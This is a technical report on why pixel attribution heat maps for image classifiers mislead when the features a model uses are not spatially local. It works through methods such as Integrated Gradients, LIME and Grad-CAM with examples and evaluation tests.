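# Why pixel attribution fails for image features that are not spatially local

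## How pixel attribution works and what "spatially local" means

Pixel attribution methods explain an image model's output for a particular image by giving every pixel a score for its part in that output. Software then displays the scores over the image as a heat map, which many papers call a saliency map. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where a heat map could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the recommendation.

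The model is usually an image classifier, a function that takes the brightness values of the pixels, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one score for each class, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball". In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a network that took colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and returned scores for 1,000 classes. Attribution deals with one class at a time and aims to divide the responsibility for that class's score, f(x), among the n inputs.

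People use a heat map to see which parts of an image the model's output depends on. To test whether their network recognised an object or its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. Bau (2024) recalls in *Salience Maps* that this was surprising because nobody had known that a dog classifier would depend on any small part of an image. Maps that highlight one small region were a discovery about certain networks and photographs, since the definition of a classifier doesn't require its evidence to be in one place.

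There was early evidence that high-scoring pixels often mark the object's location. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, expected this and tested it in a contest where entrants had to draw a box around the object. Their boxes, derived from heat maps, had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained without information about where objects were.

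### Eight ways to score a pixel

The gradient method starts from the easy case. In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and Simonyan and colleagues took the weights of that approximation as the scores:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the output changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes all n rates.

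Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the pixel's actual value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A black pixel, whose value is zero, therefore scores zero however steep the slope.

Occlusion is the grey-square experiment written as a formula. For a patch p,

occlusionₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

A patch's score is the drop in the network's output when a mask covers it. Bau notes that the choice of mask is arbitrary (a blur or a circle would work as well as a grey square) and that scanning one image takes hundreds of runs of the network.

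Covering a patch with grey involves deciding what an absent pixel looks like. This amounts to choosing a baseline, x′, the reference input (often a black or blurred image) against which a method measures attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people ordinarily blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

A baseline makes it possible to demand that the accounts balance. Completeness is the requirement that the scores aᵢ sum to the output minus the output at the baseline:

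a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.2 then means that the pixel added 0.2 units to the output, and a negative score means that it reduced the output.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, meets this requirement by construction:

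IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The method fades the image in from the baseline, averages the pixel's slope over the whole fade, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's final and baseline values. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each small step of the fade, the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of slope times step. Adding up the steps gives f(x) − f(x′), and each pixel's share of that total is its score. In practice 20 to 300 steps are enough. Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that matches the baseline scores exactly zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels score zero against a black baseline although they very probably help the model to recognise a camera.

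Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when only the pixels in a set S show their real values and all others show the baseline. Then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over every set S without pixel i

If we reveal the pixels one at a time in random order, φᵢ is the average change in the output when pixel i appears. In any one order the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), so completeness holds for the averages too. Exact values take too much computation when n is large, since there are 2ⁿ sets of pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 inputs, so for images people merge pixels into regions and estimate the values by sampling.

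LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), replaces the network near one image by something simpler. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the image version into three steps. An algorithm cuts the image into patches called superpixels; the method makes many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out and runs the network on each; and a regression finds the weights w that minimise

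Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − w·z′ )²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros showing which superpixels it keeps, and π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to the original. A superpixel's score is its coefficient in this linear approximation of the network. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, and gave every pixel in a superpixel the same score.

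Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no altered copies. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output and hand it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, the basic rule is

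Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Each unit splits the relevance it receives among its inputs, in proportion to how much each contributed to it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores sum to f(x).

Bach and colleagues also warn against relying on completeness alone, because it fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. They construct a rule that conserves the total exactly but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no part of any image can count against the prediction.

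Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly one learned pattern responds at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and average the gradient over the Z positions of each:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

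Grad-CAM adds up a network's feature maps, weighting each by its average influence on the class. It then applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so evidence against the class never appears. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks for which Selvaraju and colleagues give the size, and software stretches it to cover the image.

| Method | What the score measures | Baseline | Do the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′)? |
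|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output at the image | none | no |
| Gradient times input | slope times pixel value | black, implicitly | in special cases |
| Occlusion | drop in output when one patch goes | the covering colour | not in general |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope times distance from baseline | free choice | yes |
| Shapley values | average jump when the pixel appears | free choice | yes |
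| LRP | share of the output handed back | none in the basic rule | they sum to f(x) |
| LIME | weight in a fitted linear model | usually grey | not in general |
| Grad-CAM | weighted sum of feature maps | none | no |

The table mostly follows Sarpong and Commey, who list gradient times input as complete only for linear models, but that condition is slightly too strict. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient times input is equivalent to a common variant of LRP in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. That variant is complete, against a black baseline, if the network's layers add no constant terms.

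### Sensitivity and attribution

The "importance" of a pixel can mean either sensitivity or attribution. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when the pixel changes. Attribution, in the strict sense, is how much of the output the pixel accounts for. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, which grow into a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar returns almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second for 10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by attribution, and both rankings are correct.

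In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so an input's contribution is the slope times its distance from the baseline. In a network, the slope can be zero even when the input contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the input an attribution of 1, because moving from the baseline to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A plain gradient map of an image can miss evidence in the same way when the model has so much of it that a little more or less makes no difference to the output.

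This report says "spatially local" when it means position in the image, the sense that matters for heat maps, because "local" alone has other meanings in work on attribution. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity measures "local" because the gradient concerns tiny changes to the image, and they call measures against a baseline "global". Elsewhere, a "local" explanation is an explanation of one prediction.

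Attribution methods compute different quantities, so they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Some of this disagreement is harmless, since methods with different baselines measure different things, but it makes a single map hard to rely on. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, whether or not people find it plausible, and there is usually no known correct explanation to check it against. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a picture of a dog next to a book "greyhound". The gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book area. Most people would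 reject the Grad-CAM map, and they may be right, but they would be judging it by what they see in the picture, not by what the network computed.

### Locality and additivity

A feature is spatially local if one small patch of the image is enough to compute its value. The shape of a dog's ear and a watermark are both local. A whole-image property is a non-local feature that depends on pixels all over the image, such as mean brightness or the strength of one spatial frequency. "Small" is a matter of degree, so a dog that fills half the frame is a borderline case.

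Additivity concerns the output rather than the feature. It matters because of the form that attributions take. Lundberg and Lee observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that an explanation of a model is itself a model, and that six existing methods all use the same one:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation is a sum with one term per input, whatever function the network computes.

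Sometimes the network's output is such a sum as well. An additive output is a sum of terms, each depending on one pixel or patch alone:

f(x) = b + h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

Bach and colleagues use this additive form as their introductory example. Each term hᵢ can be any curve, not just a straight line. Removing pixel i changes the output by hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ), regardless of which other pixels are present. Pixel-by-pixel occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore all give pixel i this same value if they share a baseline and the curves are smooth enough to have slopes, which removes much of the disagreement between methods for additive outputs.

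When a model's output is not additive, part of it depends on two or more pixels jointly and cannot be rewritten as a sum of separate effects. This part is called the interaction, and the simplest example is the product of two pixel values. Ancona and colleagues asked when the scores of a set of pixels add up to the drop in output from removing the whole set, for sets of every size. They prove that all the methods they compared pass this test only if the model behaves linearly. Their intuition is that one number per pixel is too little to record how pixels act together. Interactions also show up in ordinary photographs. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same image with grey squares of different sizes, the maps changed, and only the larger squares brought out the main subject. If the output had been additive, each large square's score would have been the sum of the scores of the pixels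 under it.

A feature can be local, additive, both or neither. In the examples below, the output is the feature itself, and attribution assigns a score to each pixel.

| | Additive | Not additive |
|---|---|---|
| Local | brightness of one patch | contrast energy inside one patch |
| Not local | mean brightness of the image | agreement between two opposite corners |

Heat maps work best for features like the brightness of a patch, which is the average of the patch's pixel values. Each pixel in the patch contributes its own share, and every pixel outside it scores zero.

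Contrast energy is the average squared difference between the pixels of a patch and the patch's mean. Expanding the squares produces products of pairs of pixels, so the output is not additive across pixels, and attribution methods may divide the credit differently. The map still highlights the right patch, because pixels outside it have no effect on the output. But it does not show that the model measured contrast there rather than brightness or shape.

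Mean brightness is an equally weighted sum of all pixel values, so each pixel's attribution score is exact, but the feature has no particular location for the map to show.

Let a and b be the brightness values of the two corners and g a middle grey, and let the output be (a − g)(b − g). The output is positive when both corners are lighter than g or both are darker. Whether brightening one corner raises or lowers the output depends entirely on the other corner, at the far end of the image, so no score for one corner alone can describe its role.

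Whether a feature is additive depends on the units being scored. The contrast energy of a patch is not a sum of separate pixel contributions, but it becomes a single term if whole patches are scored instead. Larger units do not solve the problem for a feature that depends jointly on two opposite corners of the image, unless one unit contains both corners. In that case, the map no longer separates one end of the image from the other.

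Whether people can see a feature is a third property, independent of whether it is local or additive. For example, people can see that a photograph is dark overall, which is not a local feature, but they can't see a change of one brightness level in a single patch, which is both local and additive. Heat maps fail on different features for different reasons. Overall brightness is hard to map because it is not local, and agreement between corners is hard to map because it is neither local nor additive. A faint trace left by a camera's sensor is also hard to see, so even when the map highlights exactly the right pixels, a reader finds nothing recognisable there.

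## Where the methods assume that nearby pixels belong together

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values computed pixel by pixel treat the image as a list of numbers and ignore where each pixel is. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, including the baseline, and gave the network an extra first layer that put them back in order, each pixel would keep the same score. These three methods add no assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, although a convolutional network does treat neighbouring pixels specially.

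Other methods group neighbouring pixels before they compute anything. Even when a method computes its map pixel by pixel, people usually introduce the assumption later, when they smooth, look at or score the map.

### Regions, coarse masks and smoothness penalties

LIME makes this assumption in its first step, when it divides the image into superpixels. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) defines a superpixel as a connected region of similar pixels. The two usual algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, cluster pixels by both colour and position. LIME keeps or masks each superpixel whole, so a cue that is smaller than a superpixel or spans several can't get its own score.

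*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measured how much depends on the cutting. The network was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional design, trained to sort scanned documents into 16 types. The experiment ran LIME repeatedly on the same pages and compared several ways of dividing them into regions:

| Regions | Rank correlation between repeated runs | Fit of LIME's linear model (R²) |
|---|---|---|
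| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

The plain grid was the most stable even though its regions don't depend on what is on the page, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them much less stable. Part of the difference in stability therefore probably comes from the number of regions rather than how well they fit the layout. The text boxes also made it clear, where superpixels often did not, that the network was relying on identification codes printed on the documents. These codes are a known shortcut in this collection, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task.

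RISE hides random parts of an image and gives each pixel the average output over the masks M that left it visible:

scoreᵢ = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1 ]

This formula doesn't require neighbouring pixels to be masked together. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, decided against masking pixels independently because slight changes to pixel values can make a network's output change erratically, and because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks. Instead, they drew 7 by 7 grids of ones and zeros, enlarged them smoothly to the size of the image and shifted them at random. Each cell then covers about 32 by 32 pixels. They still needed 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the network per image.

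*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses this method, with 4,000 masks made from 8 by 8 grids, to look for factory defects. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that the size of the masks limits the resolution of the map, and that random shapes may not match real regions of tissue.

A third family learns the mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser search for the smallest region whose blurring lowers the class score. The mask m runs from 1 (leave the pixel alone) to 0 (blur it fully), and the optimiser minimises

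λ₁ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ Σ |∇mᵢ|^β + f(x blurred according to m)

The first term keeps the blurred area small and the last lowers the output. The middle term, total variation, is a smoothness penalty that increases with every change in the mask between neighbouring pixels. If an on-off mask at full resolution removes 1,024 pixels, it has 128 edges where its value changes when the pixels form a single 32 by 32 block, but 4,096 when they are scattered singly, which makes the penalty 32 times as high. Fong and Vedaldi also optimised a mask of only 28 by 28 values and enlarged it eightfold, so it could not select single pixels.

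Fong and Vedaldi had good reason to favour smooth masks. Without a penalty on fine patterns, the optimiser found odd masks that disrupted the network's output, such as fine swirls along the rim of a cup, or sharp marks in the sky when it should have deleted a pole. They argue that we learn little from such masks about how the network behaves under normal conditions. But a network might also rely on a fine pattern scattered over the image under normal conditions, and the penalty suppresses masks of that kind too. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) requires smooth masks instead of just favouring them. It fixes the area of the mask and admits only masks from a set of sufficiently smooth functions.

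Grad-CAM has no smoothness penalty, but when software enlarges its 14 by 14 map to 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16, and interpolation blends the squares into rounded patches. The smooth outline comes from the enlargement. (Grad-CAM also takes for granted that a cell describes the pixels underneath it, which is not always true.)

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) states the assumption more openly than most papers. It recommends blurring the masks for large images because adjacent pixels form low-level features, and it describes this choice as a trade-off between an explanation's usefulness and its correctness.

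### Smoothing and reading the finished map

Pixel-by-pixel attribution maps tend to look like noise. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele tested whether they contain any signal. They put four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, 448 pixels on a side, and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class. With gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside that photograph as inside it.

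After the maps were blurred with a smoothing window 257 pixels wide, which is wider than a single photograph, Integrated Gradients located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did on VGG11, a plain convolutional network. The two methods also agreed more on which images were easy, with the rank correlation between their localisation scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80.

Blurring is defensible here because it lets positive and negative scores cancel, leaving the net contribution of a neighbourhood, and completeness makes that sum meaningful. But the blurred map is coarser and no longer separates the contributions of individual pixels. Blurring also doesn't always help. With gradient times input, it worked on VGG11 but failed on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues traced the difference to batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside the network and so scrambles the signs of the contributions.

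People make a similar assumption when they judge attribution maps by eye. Fong and Vedaldi criticise gradient maps for strong responses in "apparently non-relevant image regions", and Petsiuk and colleagues call stray scores in some of their own maps "background noise", which they attribute partly to sampling. Both judgements may well be right, but a viewer who expects a blob will take scattered scores for noise even when the network really used scattered evidence.

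### Why grouping neighbours is reasonable

Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same brightness. Suppose that three networks take two such pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, and output x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 respectively. Their outputs are practically identical on ordinary photographs. Against a black baseline, the first network's attribution goes entirely to the first pixel, the second's goes entirely to the second, and the third's is split almost equally between them. The total for the pair is nearly the same in all three. Retraining can therefore change the ranking of pixels inside a patch while barely changing the patch's total score.

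*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. It calls a ranking of features "complete" if it orders every pair, which is unrelated to the completeness of scores that add up. When features are so strongly correlated that equally good models rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is short. A faithful ranking has to match each model's order and a stable one has to be the same for all the models, but the models order the features differently.

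Retraining can reverse the importance ranking of two correlated features up to half the time, and Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem is about the overall importance of features in a model, and most of their data are tables. Applying it to the pixels of a single photograph is therefore an inference, but the same mechanism appears in the three small networks above. They recommend averaging over many trained models and reporting a tie between interchangeable features. Scoring a whole patch also treats its pixels as tied, and it takes less computation than training many models.

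It is also much less work. Fifty superpixels have about 10¹⁵ subsets, while the number of subsets of 50,176 pixels has some 15,000 digits.

The argument from correlation does not hold if a network computes the difference between two pixels, x₁ − x₂, because the pixels are then not interchangeable, even if they are highly correlated. Fine textures and sensor traces consist largely of small differences between neighbouring pixels.

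### BagNets: classifying by small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a classifier can perform using only local evidence. ImageNet is the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their model, BagNet, is a modified ResNet-50 that scores each small patch separately for every class and then averages the scores, ignoring where the patches were. Because the output is an average of patch scores, a heat map of those scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed, without an attribution method.

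With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 80.5% of the time. This matched AlexNet, the network that had started the deep-learning boom in 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%. The maps showed that the BagNets often recognised a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

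Brendel and Bethge then checked whether ordinary networks worked similarly. They masked image patches one at a time and all together. If the output is additive over patches, the drops from masking each patch separately add up to the drop from masking them all at once. VGG-16, an older network, showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

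BagNet maps identified the regions that other networks relied on better than those networks' own attributions did. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 highest-scoring squares of 8 by 8 pixels, the average probability of VGG-16's top class fell to 0.151 with a BagNet map and to 0.250 with Integrated Gradients. For the deeper ResNet-152, the figures were 0.371 and 0.580. Masking compact squares favours maps with compact regions, but the results still suggest that much of the information these networks used on ImageNet was in small patches. Petsiuk and colleagues and Fong and Vedaldi developed their methods on photographs of this kind, where assuming locality does little harm.

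### What newer region-based methods gain

Recent methods keep the regions but choose or combine them better. In *Soft Local Completeness*, Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues argue that completeness is a weak requirement because even a flat map can meet it after rescaling, so they apply it to many parts of the image at once. They black out random patches, run the network, and adjust the map until the scores of the visible pixels add up as close as possible to the output for the altered image minus the output for a black image. A total-variation penalty keeps the map smooth.

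They compared methods with two tests from Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and a good map makes the output fall quickly. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the DenseNet-201 network, the gap between the two results was 51.4 points for the new method, 46.7 for the best rival, 38.7 for RISE and 32.9 for Integrated Gradients.

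Fixed regions work poorly on very large images. A 7 by 7 grid on a microscope slide of several billion pixels has cells far bigger than a small tumour. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, search from coarse to fine. They divide the image into 16 squares, replace each in turn with a coarse average, and record the change in output. If a square's effect is more than a quarter of the largest, they split it into four and repeat the search. They then use a regression on 127 random masks to rank the squares left undivided.

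In synthetic images up to 8,192 pixels wide, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the target at least 99.5% of the time. Doubling the width added only 4.7 runs of the network on average. Methods whose regions grew with the image succeeded at most 7% of the time at the largest size. On real slides, the search took a median of 176 runs. On average, it separated tumour from nearby tissue better than the other masking methods did, but Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations, located tumours better.

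Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss redundant or interacting regions, because removing one of them alone may change nothing, and that it takes more computation when the evidence is diffuse. With their settings, if all 16 squares mattered equally, and all their parts did too, the search would reach its limit of 2,048 runs during the fourth round of splitting. If the output were the mean brightness of the image, the search would find nothing, since replacing a square with averages of its own pixels leaves the mean unchanged.

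### Tests that score a map by its position

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies on an object of the right class. The original version allowed a 15-pixel margin, to be fair to a method whose maps were only 7 cells across. Danese and colleagues dropped the margin because it favours coarse maps.

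Photographers put their subjects in the middle, which inflates the methods' scores. Always pointing at the centre, without using the network, scored 69.5% on one standard collection of photographs and 27.7% on a more crowded one. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on the first collection with one of the networks, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre.

Petsiuk and colleagues object to the whole idea of using the object as the answer key. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a map that correctly highlights the road loses marks. The experiment with four photographs, known as the grid pointing game, avoids hand-drawn boxes, since the right answer is a whole photograph. For photograph i, the score is

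Lᵢ = positive attribution inside photograph i / positive attribution in the whole grid

But the network takes the entire grid as input. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, two photographs in the grid showed different breeds of dog, and features of one dog affected the score for the other. An attribution map that showed this influence would be correct but would be rated lower for showing it.

A modified version of the game therefore gave each photograph its own output, with no connection to the other photographs, so any attribution outside that photograph was certainly wrong. Gradients and Integrated Gradients, which had done poorly in the original game, were almost perfect in this one without any blurring. Grad-CAM did worse than before. When the same class appeared twice, it highlighted both instances, though only one could have affected the output.

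Even this stricter test doesn't measure whether the scores within a photograph are correct. A map gets full marks for highlighting the dog whether the network responded to the shape of its ear, the contrast of its fur or the brightness of that corner.

The grid game cannot be used to distinguish a correct map from a useless one when the evidence has no location. Suppose the output is the mean brightness of a grid whose pixels are all equally bright. The correct map gives every pixel the same score, so a quarter of the total falls on each photograph and L = 0.25. Danese and colleagues included two controls that do not depend on the network, a random map and a blob in the centre of the image, and both scored 0.250.

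## Properties spread over the whole image

For a model that outputs mean brightness, the heat map of a real photograph is more misleading than the flat map of an evenly bright image, because it contains a lot of structure, none of which comes from the model.

### Mean brightness

Let each of N pixels have a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the output be the mean:

f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N

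This model is linear, with a slope of 1/N for every pixel. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the Shapley value of input i in a linear model as φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the input's weight and μᵢ is its average value in the reference data. With a black baseline, μᵢ is zero, and gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, one-pixel occlusion and Shapley values all give pixel i the score xᵢ/N, so the heat map is a copy of the photograph.

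Suppose a white dog with brightness 0.9 fills a tenth of the picture, and the rest is dark grass with brightness 0.1. The mean brightness is 0.18. Half of it comes from the dog, and each dog pixel gets nine times the attribution of each grass pixel. The attribution map therefore highlights the dog, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the model had detected it.

Halving the brightness of the whole photograph halves the model's output and every pixel's score. But display software usually scales its colours to the map's own values. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), for example, recommends capping the scale at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the map almost entirely black. After such scaling, the bright and dark photographs have identical heat maps, although brightness is the only thing the model measures.

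Changing the baseline changes the picture but doesn't help:

| Baseline | Score of pixel i | What the map looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Black | xᵢ/N | the photograph |
| White | (xᵢ − 1)/N | its negative, with every score zero or below |
| Average training image | (xᵢ − μᵢ)/N | the difference from the average image |
| Blurred copy | (xᵢ − blurred xᵢ)/N | edges and fine texture |

Blurring an image barely changes its mean, so with a blurred baseline the scores sum to about zero by completeness, and the map shows edges even though the model doesn't detect them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) notes that this baseline favours fine detail, and also considers averaging over many random baselines. For a linear model and uniform noise, averaging gives the same scores as a mid-grey baseline.

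### Eight alternating pixels

The second example is a row of eight pixels with the values 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and so on. The output measures how strongly the row alternates:

f(x) = ⅛ (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅ − x₆ + x₇ − x₈) = 0.1

With a black baseline, each light pixel scores 0.6/8 = +0.075 and each dark pixel scores −0.4/8 = −0.05. The scores of the four light and four dark pixels sum to the output, 0.1, as completeness requires. Their absolute values sum to 0.5, five times the output, because most of the positive and negative scores cancel in the signed sum.

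If the row were an even grey of 0.5, the output would be zero, but the scores would still be +0.0625 and −0.0625, and their absolute values would still sum to 0.5. Adding the pattern moves each score by only 0.0125. Nearly everything in the map reflects the pixels' average brightness, which does not affect the output.

Many heat maps show absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. In the row of eight, the absolute scores are 0.075 and 0.05, the same scores that the mean-brightness model would give those pixels, so two models that measure different things have the same heat map. Smoothing doesn't separate the pattern from the background either, since any two neighbouring scores average 0.0125 and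 the smoothed map is flat. A mid-grey baseline removes the cancellation, but it gives all eight pixels +0.0125, so that map is also flat.

The signed maps of both models are correct in a strong sense, since removing any set of pixels changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores. Yet neither map names the property that the model measures. (A single score would do for the row if the unit were a wave instead of a pixel.)

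The plain gradient does better here. Its signed values alternate between +1/8 and −1/8, so a viewer who saw them at full resolution could recognise the pattern. For mean brightness the gradient is the same at every pixel, which correctly shows the model's weights, but a viewer would probably mistake it for a plotting error. Both results depend on the models being linear. Smilkov and colleagues found that in a deep network, the gradient at a single pixel can fluctuate sharply between two photographs that look the same to a person. A regular pattern of weights would be much harder to recognise in such a map, and taking absolute values would erase the alternation.

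### Multiplying by the pixel value

The copy of the photograph appears in the map because the method multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value, or by the difference between that value and the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can therefore produce an edge in the map even if the slopes have none.

Multiplying by the input also makes the map depend on how the software encodes brightness. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks for recognising handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images with 1 subtracted from every value. A constant in the second network's first layer cancelled the shift, so the two networks had identical outputs and gradients. Their plain gradient maps therefore matched, but gradient times input, LRP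 and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps for the two networks.

Using the darkest value in each encoding as the baseline fixed Integrated Gradients, because the baseline then shifted with the images. Kindermans and colleagues next added a fixed checkered pattern to every input and had the first layer cancel it. The checkers appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they tried. Because the baseline now represents a different picture, one could argue that the maps are correct for a different comparison. However, a user who keeps the default baseline has not chosen that comparison.

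One way to test how much of a map comes from the image alone is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and compare the maps before and after, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed. A map that is useful for debugging should change, since the weights hold everything the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) ran this test on Inception, an image classifier, randomising it layer by layer from the output down. The Integrated Gradients maps kept the photograph's outlines throughout. Without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the maps looked random from the third layer on, and their structural similarity to the original maps was almost half as high as with the factor.

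However, the rank correlation between the original and new pixel scores fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized, with or without the factor. The scores therefore did change with the weights, but the outline, which is what people look at, remained. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps made with and without the factor.

### Networks that learned to use brightness

In the most direct test so far on a trained network, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026, *Feature salience*) deliberately made overall brightness a shortcut. They converted 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles to three channels (hue, lightness and saturation), then adjusted the lightness values of each image to follow one of three distributions, with means of one third (dark), one half (normal) and two thirds (bright).

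In the confounded version of the data, half of the animal pictures were dark, half of the vehicle pictures were bright, and the rest were normal. In the balanced version, a quarter of each class was dark and a quarter bright, so lightness did not predict the class. The baseline version had only normal images. Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from each class (0.5 is guessing).

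| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.968 | 0.643 | 0.870 |
| Balanced | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| Baseline | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.898 |

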